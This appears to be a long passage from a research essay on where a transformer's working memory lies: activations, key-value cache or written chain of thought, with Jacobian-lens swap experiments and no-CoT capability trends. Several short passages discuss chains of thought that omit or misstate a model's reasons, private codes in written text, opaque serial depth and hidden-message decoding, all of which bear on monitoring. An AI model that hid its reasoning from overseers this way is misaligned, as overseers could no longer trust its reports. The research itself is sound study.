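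They illustrate the idea with a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Anything the person will need later has to be written down.

The analogy makes unwritten work look harder to reuse than it is. The person loses every private calculation and must repeat any that are needed within the next ten seconds. A transformer can reuse its earlier calculations without using extra layers, whether the software kept the cache or rebuilt it. A closer analogy would let the person keep private notes but read them only late in each round. A note made 7.5 seconds into one round, the equivalent of layer 60 of 80, would be readable from 7.5 seconds into every later round. The person would therefore never have more than 2.5 seconds to build on it without using the board.

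The text also doesn't count as working memory just because the model's state can be recomputed from it. In PBWM's letter task, someone could recompute which letter the network is holding from a list of all the trials so far, together with the network's initial weights and random seed. The list determines which letter that is, but the network's deep layers hold it, so the list isn't the network's working memory. A transformer is more closely tied to its text than PBWM is to that list, because it can be restarted from the text at any point. But in ordinary generation, the model processes only the newest token and gets everything older from the cache.

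An intervention could test whether the text determines the content while the cache carries it. An experimenter could edit the cached vectors at the question's last token so that they represent "ant", without changing the text. If the answer changes from "8" to "6", later computation was using the cache. The experimenter could then delete the cache and rebuild it from the unchanged text, which should bring back "spider" and the answer "8". Both results can hold in the same model, because later computation can use the cache even though the text is enough to rebuild it.

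### Text as state and text as explanation

Text that carries a computation forward doesn't have to describe that computation. Levy and colleagues make the point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A function that reads the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can compute the sixth number as $1 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 14 \cdot 1 = 42$. The sequence contains everything the function needs, but it doesn't include the multiplications and additions. Someone who saw only the sequence could guess the rule but couldn't be sure of it.

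Two variations widen the gap between what a function computes and what a reader can learn from its text. One function computes two numbers per call but writes only the second, so it writes 1, 5 and 42. A reader never sees the other numbers, and the function has to recompute them whenever it needs them. Another function adds 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. This text works just as well for the function, but a reader who takes the numbers literally gets every one wrong.

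These functions are invented, so they show only that text *can* work as state while failing as an explanation. Levy and colleagues leave open how much real models use private codes. They suggest such codes may be uncommon because training on vast amounts of ordinary language may push models to use words with their ordinary meanings.

Evidence that a chain of thought omits or misstates a model's reasons doesn't count against treating the chain as working memory, because working memory doesn't have to describe the reasoning it supports. Delay-period firing in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, for example, guides its next eye movement without describing how the monkey will plan it.

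### 17 bits against 131,072

A written token carries far less information than the vector that produced it can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. A residual stream vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up $8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ bits. (The match between the vocabulary size and the number of bits is a coincidence.) By this count, the vector can hold about 7,700 times as much information as the token.

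But the figure for the vector is only an upper bound, because it counts every pattern of bits the hardware could store. A trained model produces very few of these patterns, and many differences between them are too small to affect what later layers do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a more functional estimate, on the order of tens of concepts in the J-space at one position.

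The vector also can't contain more information about the past than the text does, because the text and the weights determine the vector. After 1,000 tokens, the text contains at most 17,000 bits, and the vector's size becomes the tighter limit only after about 7,700 tokens. The text limits the information in the cache too. If each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, the cache grows by about 2.6 million bits with every token, but each token adds at most 17 bits of new information.

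Seventeen bits is the maximum, and a token usually carries less because it is easy to predict. For example, if the model gives "spider" a probability of 0.6, "insect" 0.3 and a third word 0.1, the sampled word carries only about 1.3 bits on average.

However, bits are a poor measure of what writing achieves. The question already implied "spider", so writing the word adds almost no bits of information, but it makes a result from layer 60 available at layer 1, where the model can start a new 80-layer computation from it. A short name can also let the model retrieve a lot from its weights, such as the number of legs a spider has. A token's small size matters more when the intermediate result has no short name, such as a set of half-formed possibilities that the model would have to spell out or discard.

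### What the theorems say about written steps

Complexity theory makes the depth argument precise by describing how the necessary resources grow with input length $n$. A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size in $n$ can solve, using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

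Tracking a long series of changes is probably beyond TC⁰. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row, given a list of $n$ rearrangements. Complexity theorists widely believe that no family of TC⁰ circuits can do this for every $n$. A transformer can do it by writing the order after each rearrangement. At each step, attention finds the next rearrangement in the list, an MLP applies it to the order just written, and the model writes the new order.

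Merrill and Sabharwal prove general results about how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve.

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
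| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof for longer computations simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records a single step, giving the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moved, rather than the whole tape. An attention head recovers a cell's current contents by retrieving the symbol most recently written there. This allows a form of selective replacement, in which a new value replaces the old one in one cell without affecting the others, although the old value remains in the text.

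The positive results assume an idealised transformer. Each attention head spreads all its weight evenly over the positions it selects. A position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Each layer can rescale just a chosen part of the vector. Numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the special attention or rescaling, but the claim that written steps add power for problems like the cups depends on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

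*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes more realistic precision, with a fixed number of bits for every number and rounding after each operation. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, provided that the width of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The result allows a different model for each input length, so it doesn't show that one model can work for all lengths.

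They also trained transformers on four kinds of problem. One layer was enough to tell whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, which can be worked out in parallel. The other three problems, composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, are thought to need serial work. On these, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with a chain of thought succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

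The limits are stronger evidence about working memory than the constructions. A limit applies however a model was trained, whereas a construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. The limits show that no fixed number of layers can handle ever longer serial problems without written steps, but an 80-layer model may have enough layers for any particular question. The theorems therefore support written text as the store for long serial reasoning, but experiments are needed to determine what serves as the store for short reasoning, such as the spider question.

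### When vectors can go back to the bottom

A standard model has to write a token to pass a result from its late layers back to its early ones, but some other designs can do this without one. Xu and Sato (2025) analyse two of these designs in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. Coconut feeds the final hidden vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. A looped transformer passes the vectors at all positions through the same block of layers repeatedly.

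The advantage is greatest when parts of a problem can be solved in parallel. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds: four additions, then two, then one. A chain of thought that writes each sum needs seven steps, while a model that passes vectors back needs three, if its vectors are large enough to hold all of a round's sums. Xu and Sato prove a general version of this separation. They assume that certain circuit classes differ, that the vectors can grow with the problem and that each input length can have its own model.

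In Xu and Sato's experiments on arithmetic expressions, a looped transformer reached 99.4% accuracy with 4 loops, while models with a chain of thought reached 82.5% with 64 steps. Running a loop takes more arithmetic than generating a token because it recomputes every position, but Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is comparable.

Sampling a token loses detail on the way back to layer 1, but its randomness also gives written reasoning an advantage. For some counting problems that are too hard to solve exactly, a computer can estimate the answer by averaging many random trials. A chain of thought can do this because its tokens are sampled. The latent steps that Xu and Sato analyse are deterministic, so they can't, assuming that some of these problems have no efficient deterministic approximation.

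Text diffusion models blur the distinction between text and vectors. They draft a block of tokens together and revise it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the opaque serial depth of one such model, which passes both draft tokens and vectors from round to round. If people can interpret what passes between rounds, the upper bound is 23,571 operations, 1.1 times the 21,235 of a comparable model that writes one token at a time. If they can't, the bound is roughly 48 times larger, because the computation may run through 48 rounds without an interpretable break. In practice, the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Conclusions about working memory in standard transformers may not apply to text diffusion models.

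### The cache as a third candidate

In a standard transformer, the internal activations now seem to contain two candidates for working memory instead of one. The residual stream at a position is used during a single pass, and the cache stores what later passes can retrieve. The table compares both with the written text, using the sizes assumed above.

| | Residual stream | Key-value cache | Written text |
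|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | One pass at one position | As long as the software keeps it | As long as the software keeps it |
| Where the model can use a result from layer 60 | Layers 61–80 at the same position | Layers 61–80 at later positions | All layers at later positions, once written |
| Ceiling per token | 131,072 bits at any one layer | About 2.6 million bits | 17 bits |
| Can hold an unwritten result | Yes | Yes | No |

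*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes the division to a transformer's two time dimensions. One runs across the layers, which refine the model's understanding of the current token in a fixed number of steps. The other runs across the sequence, where attention retrieves information from the past. In the brain, recurrent activity does both. A single function of the prefrontal cortex could therefore have two counterparts in a transformer, with the cache holding information and the residual stream processing it.

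The cache best fits the activity-silent account of storage in the brain, because a stored key and value have no effect until a later query matches them. *Verbalizable Representations* makes the same comparison and notes a known mathematical relationship between attention and synaptic memory mechanisms. It also suggests that the contents of a model's workspace may change more abruptly from token to token than a person's, because with attention the model doesn't have to keep them active.

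Judged by the tests for prefrontal working memory, the cache does well on persistence and on independence from output. It does worse on the others:

- **Selective replacement.** A cached key or value never changes. If a story corrects "spider" to "ant", both remain, and the model has to learn to prefer the newer one when it reads.
- **Learned admission.** Every token adds keys and values in every layer. Training shapes what they contain, but nothing like PBWM's input gate keeps a token out. Selection has to happen when attention reads the cache, which makes it closer to output gating.
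- **Limited capacity.** The cache grows with the text and keeps old contents as exact as new ones, with nothing like the forgetting in the pinging experiments.

The cache is therefore a better match for the silent trace than for working memory as a whole. It could still be the storage in a larger system where attention selects a few contents and the residual stream holds them while the model uses them. Working memory's limited capacity would then have to come from attention or the residual stream, because the cache doesn't supply it.

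Even this combined system runs out of layers, because attention can deliver a retrieved result only to layers above the one that produced it. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests treating the writing and rereading of tokens as part of the workspace's operation. On that view, the workspace has no limit on its serial depth, but at every token its contents must pass through a narrow channel to reach the early layers again. This is the strongest architectural case that activations and text share the role of working memory. If this view is right, a model should depend on its written results most when a problem has more dependent steps than its layers can complete in one pass, and least when the whole computation fits in one pass.

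## Checking whether silent activations carry intermediate results

The model should be able to work out how many legs the animal that spins webs has in a single pass, so the question can test the activations without written reasoning. If the activations serve as working memory, "spider" should be present in them and the answer should depend on it. A correct "8" doesn't establish either condition, because the model could have reached the number some other way.

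### From a two-hop question to a swap

Researchers call this a two-hop question. The first hop leads from "the animal that spins webs" to an unstated intermediate, the bridge entity "spider", and the second leads from "spider" to its number of legs. To find out whether a model takes both hops silently, an experimenter can follow these steps:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly without written reasoning, and whose bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the answer.
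2. Rule out shortcuts that skip the bridge entity.
3. Look for the bridge entity in the activations.
4. Replace it with another entity that has a different answer, and leave everything else alone.
5. Check whether the model now gives the answer that fits the replacement.

Even the first step can fail. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens did not reliably beat random guessing on a very simple two-hop question about birth years.

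A model could take a shortcut by linking web-spinning animals directly to eight legs, because texts about these animals often mention eight legs. Training doesn't discourage this. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) points out that when a model answers silently, the training signal depends only on whether the answer is right, so a memorised answer scores as well as a reasoned one.

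One common filter keeps only the questions for which the model also answers each hop correctly when asked separately. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this filter, but it also cites work in which models answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the fact needed for the first hop. A model can answer each hop correctly and still use a shortcut to answer the full question, so the filter can't replace steps 4 and 5.

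Step 3 isn't enough either, since an activation can contain information that the model never uses. In the *Lessons* experiments, an extra training objective encouraged models to represent the bridge entity while reading the question, but their silent two-hop accuracy didn't improve.

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues asked whether language models reason silently over several hops. That same year, Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones in *Hopping Too Late*, which improved answers to multi-hop questions, according to Liu and colleagues. The result fits the depth limit of a transformer. If the model finds the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) in a late layer, copying it to an earlier layer leaves more layers for the second hop.

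Other researchers trained models on multi-hop tasks. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity was readable by layer 5, where the model moved from the first hop to the second. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models looked up bridge entities one after another at progressively higher layers. Its interventions used pairs of questions that differed only in the entity at one hop, which isolated that entity's effect. But a model trained on such chains may work differently from one trained mostly on ordinary text.

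### Reading a concept with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the most detailed experiments on large general-purpose models. Their Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, an older tool that converts the residual stream at a middle layer into word scores as if the model ended there. The logit lens works well near the final layers but badly in earlier ones, where the same concept may correspond to a different direction in the stream.

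The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring what a change at layer $\ell$ does to the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \underset{i \le j}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

The fraction is a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a tiny change to the residual stream at token position $i$ would alter the stream at the last layer, $L$, at the same position or a later one, $j$. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output steps:

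$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the matrix that scores each vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ were the identity, this would be the logit lens.

The lens can identify an intermediate result because it averages over many contexts. In the spider question, an activation for "spider" makes the word "8" more likely. In other contexts, it might make "venom" or "silk" more likely. Averaging should largely cancel these particular effects, leaving a general tendency to produce the word "spider".

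This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted mixtures of these vectors could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

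Layer numbers run from 0 to 100 by depth. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens returns mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92 it returns concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers it returns the word the model is about to write. For example, on a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, it shows "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### Replacing the spider with an ant

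On the spider question, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To replace it, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_{\text{spider}}\ \ v_{\text{ant}}]$ and measure how much of each the activation contains:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{swapped}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, finds the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. For example, if an activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would subtract 4 units of the "spider" vector and add 4 of the "ant" vector. The rest of the activation stays the same.

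Making the swap at every token position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain a little of "8", and the "ant" vector a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly, without any second hop. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as expected if the model uses "spider" to work out "8".

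Another experiment weakens the objection that the swapped-in vector already contains the answer. The researchers made the same swap, from "France" to "China", on prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. If the vector supplied these answers directly, it would have to contain all three, and the model would have to output the right one for each prompt.

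Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries, which were strongly present in the J-space beforehand, and poorly for number words, which were weakly present. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

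An intermediate result can be a plan as well as a fact. When the model completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. In another test, the model chose between A and B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad. Swapping the concepts "repeat" and "switch" with each other reversed its next choice.

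These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but vectors outside the J-space might do so just as well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with representations built without the lens. For each bridge entity, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all bridge entities. They split the result into a J-space part, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, then ran the swap on 90 questions.

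| What the experimenters swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. When the experimenters changed only the remainder, later layers could apparently work out the new concept from it and write it into the J-space. Holding the J-space fixed prevented this, and the effect nearly vanished. This is the best evidence that a small part of the activations carries the intermediate result the model later uses, even though most of the information about that result is elsewhere.

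A causal test also needs control tasks that the intervention does not impair. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Ablating the strongest J-lens vectors was similarly selective. The heaviest ablation reduced two-hop accuracy to close to zero but barely affected performance on simple classification and multiple-choice tests.

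### The order of the hops

If a model works through a chain of results, they should appear in order from earlier to later layers. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 49, to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens rankings, 21, 42 and 49 began to rise together, but 21 reached the top first, at around layer 71. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also report that changing activations affected the computation at these depths.

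Liu and colleagues got less clear results in two smaller models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B. They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the model continue from it to show what the activation encodes. For questions with up to four hops, they recorded the earliest layer at which they could decode each entity in the chain.

With two hops, the bridge entity became decodable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, it did so at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the question's subject, and the answer followed at layer 10.1, at the last token of the question. With four hops, the answer became decodable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They suggest that the early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers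 selects the ones needed to answer the question.

A model may not rely on an answer that can be decoded early, so Liu and colleagues disrupted activations in the early layers and measured the effect on the correct answer. In GPT-J, disrupting the last tokens of the question did more damage than disrupting the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. The same disruption of the last tokens did much less damage in Llama 3, the stronger model. Liu and colleagues compare the early answer to an intuition that can influence the final choice without being part of the reasoning, and that matters more when the model is weak or the question is hard.

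Liu and colleagues didn't find layer-order inversion on two-hop questions, so it doesn't undermine the swaps there. It is a concern for longer chains because a model may combine step-by-step work with a direct guess. Finding three bridge entities therefore doesn't show that the model used each to find the next. The arithmetic example is encouraging on this point, but it is a close study of one calculation and gives no success rate for long chains.

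### Attempts to repeat the results

Anthropic invited an outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, whose author worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of, and instructing it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The experiments on intermediate concepts in other languages also worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which the review attributes to possible mistakes or to the model being less capable.

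The two-hop result was the hardest to reconcile with a store of intermediate results. Swapping the bridge entity changed the answers a little, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, as would be expected if the bridge swap works only because the bridge's vector resembles the answer's. The reviewer attributes this to the choice of questions. For instance, "Paris" may be close to "France" plus a general direction for "capital city", in which case a model could combine the two in one step, without a second hop. The reviewer still finds the original evidence for a store of intermediate results persuasive, citing the 17% difference in depth, the choice between A and B, and the arithmetic.

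A separate attempt, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, measuring how highly each lens ranked the word the model would write next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. It was also better at predicting words further ahead, which the Jacobian lens should do well.

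But predicting the next word is a poor test of whether a lens can find an intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues rejected another method, the tuned lens, because it predicts outputs so well that it skips the intermediate results. On the Mars question, it shows the answer, "red", from layer 38 onwards. The GPT-2 experiments didn't include any swaps and used models that were tiny by current standards, but they do give a reason to doubt that the lens works on every model.

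The closest independent support comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues (not the Li who studied circuits and chains of thought). *Verbalizable Representations* reports that they used the logit lens to find the bridge entity in middle layers and changed the answer by altering the directions they found. The basic swap therefore doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens. The finding that the J-space accounts for most of the effect has so far come only from Anthropic's own models.

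### How much the J-space holds

To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The typical count was about 25. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that this far exceeds the usual estimates of three or four items for human working memory. They suggest the figure may be too high because several words can describe different facets of one object or scene. For instance, after the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

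A second experiment came closer to counting separate items. The model read lists of 80 words, and after each word the researchers checked which words from the list were among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read appeared there across all the workspace layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. The number stayed flat as the model read more words, because earlier ones dropped out.

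By contrast, when all the words in a list came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The J-space was evidently representing the category, so the high count is weak evidence of memory for the list. When a list switched from eight animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

This clearing of old contents is closer to prefrontal working memory than anything in the key-value cache, which keeps everything. But the model was only reading and didn't have to recall the words. It might still have been able to repeat them from the cache after they left the J-space. The capacity test requires performance to decline as a task demands more contents at once.

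Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of a capacity limit. The model could represent two concepts at the same token, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate and consider it unclear whether the limit resembles the human one. A stronger test would increase the number of unrelated intermediate results needed to solve a problem silently, from one to two to four and so on, and check whether errors increase as items disappear from the J-space.

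### Working memory or global workspace

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which gave the Anthropic work its title. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a close functional parallel to this workspace, but they list several differences, two of which are also relevant to working memory.

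Ignition is the sudden, all-or-none entry of content into the brain's workspace. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the first draft had not shown ignition in the model, and Anthropic's researchers added a test. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", varying the proportions in small steps. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache welcome the result but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

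A sharp threshold is interesting for working memory because a gate should also either admit content or keep it out. But a threshold alone isn't a gate in the PBWM sense, because it could settle which of two readings is right without controlling whether the result gets stored. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space.

The same information can enter the J-space or stay outside it, depending on the task. When the model continued a passage with fixed line widths, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no character counts appeared in the J-space. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear there, and swapping them changed its answer.

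Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment on how the model uses a concept already in the J-space. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with how the prefrontal cortex suppresses a dominant response.

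Their other objection is that the brain's workspace sustains its contents through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. They partly answer this themselves, noting that successive layers can imitate successive moments of recurrent processing and that the tokens a model generates feed back into its later passes. The first reply works for calculation, since 21 in one layer can lead to 42 in a higher one, but not for storage beyond a single pass. The second reply works only if the model writes something.

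In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, izaktait rejects the workspace label because of the missing loops. A global workspace needs parallel modules that compete to submit information and then receive the winning content back, but a standard transformer has neither the competition nor the feedback. izaktait considers working memory a better description of the J-space, because the J-space holds transient information during processing, even if that information never reaches the output. The *Review* also describes a "working memory" for intermediate variables during a forward pass.

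That description fits the swaps better than "global workspace" does, but it uses "working memory" in a weak sense. Any multi-step computation must hold its intermediate results somewhere until it uses them. Prefrontal working memory also protects its contents over time and keeps track of which item goes where. The lens can't yet test for that kind of tracking. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how the model relates them, so in a problem about two animals it wouldn't reveal which number of legs belonged to which animal.

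Gurnee and colleagues list other limitations. The lens has vectors only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Some readouts make no sense to people. The early layers may also appear empty only because of the method, and *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes a modified lens to address this. Failing to find a concept with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

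### From one pass to many tokens

The swaps show that later layers use a silent intermediate result to reach the answer, but not that the model can hold that result over a delay. In most of these experiments, the model had to answer immediately after the prompt. The experimenters also made each swap at every token position, so a changed answer doesn't reveal where the content had been or whether it moved from one position to another.

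The experiments on holding a concept in mind come closer to a delay task. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the strongest concept in several layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. The rest of the word became strongest only in the last layers. Without the instruction, such concepts almost never appeared. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept was much weaker than when it was told to think about it, but still present. People similarly find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to.

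This is good evidence that the representation is independent of the output, because the model represented one thing while writing another. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because the instruction stayed in the prompt and attention could fetch it again at every token. A variant of the experiment suggests that something like this happened. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout at a single token changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" from lower to higher layers. A model that was only holding a result it had computed earlier would not need to go through "nine" again.

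An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides better evidence of transfer between tokens. They inserted a concept, such as "lightning", into the model's activations while it read the user's message, then asked whether it had detected an inserted thought. The model often named the right concept without having written the word in between. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers best suited to carrying J-space contents between positions. Ablating these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not reduce it. Attention can evidently retrieve an unwritten concept from earlier tokens, which is how a silent trace in the key-value cache would work. But the researchers inserted the concept, so the result doesn't show that the model would store one on its own.

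Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal has to link two stimuli separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted it for a language model. A sequence that starts with "violin", for example, always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word after longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space may therefore help to bridge a delay, but it could do so by encoding the first word, keeping it active during the gap, or retrieving it at the end.

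Swaps at selected positions could distinguish these possibilities. A prompt would imply "spider", continue with an unrelated passage, and then ask for the number of legs. If replacing "spider" with "ant" only during the unrelated passage changed the answer to "6", the model would be keeping the concept active, as the sustained-firing account of the prefrontal cortex requires. If that swap had no effect, but changing the keys and values stored before the passage changed the answer, the cache would be carrying the concept across the passage, and the model would then be using it in the J-space.

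## Measuring how far reasoning goes without written steps

Swapping "spider" for "ant" showed that a model can use a result it hasn't written down to reach its answer, but the spider question takes a person only a few seconds. If a model's activations could support nothing harder without written steps, they would be a poor counterpart of prefrontal working memory, which people use for mental arithmetic and planning. The next question is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down.

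### Timing an immediate answer

Researchers measure how far a model can reason without written steps by making it answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them easy, and told them to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of the problems correctly.

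One problem asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the next has 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right, but it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are eight. (In both cases the prompt repeated the problem five times, which helps a little.)

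To compare problems of different kinds, researchers estimate how long each one takes a person, then fit a curve to the model's success rate:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, and the fit determines $a$ and $b$. Longer problems are usually harder, so $a$ is negative. The 50% time horizon, where $p$ equals one half, is $e^{-b/a}$. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor. The model solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes.

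*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, extended this method to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) The paper was part of a 2026 project that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran with several partners. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, the use of software tools, and safety-related tasks such as decoding hidden messages. The human times assume that people have pencil, paper and a calculator. Some of these times came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

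Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by having o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempt it eight times and taking the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a correct answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take a person about three minutes, or o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The difficulty of the questions that models can answer this way, measured in human time, has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Measured in o3-mini tokens, it has doubled every 437 days. Within individual domains, the doubling time for human minutes ranges from 246 to 387 days.

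METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. The trends were measured on different tasks, which may account for part of the gap. Still, models seem to have improved faster when they could write, which suggests that activations can't easily replace written reasoning.

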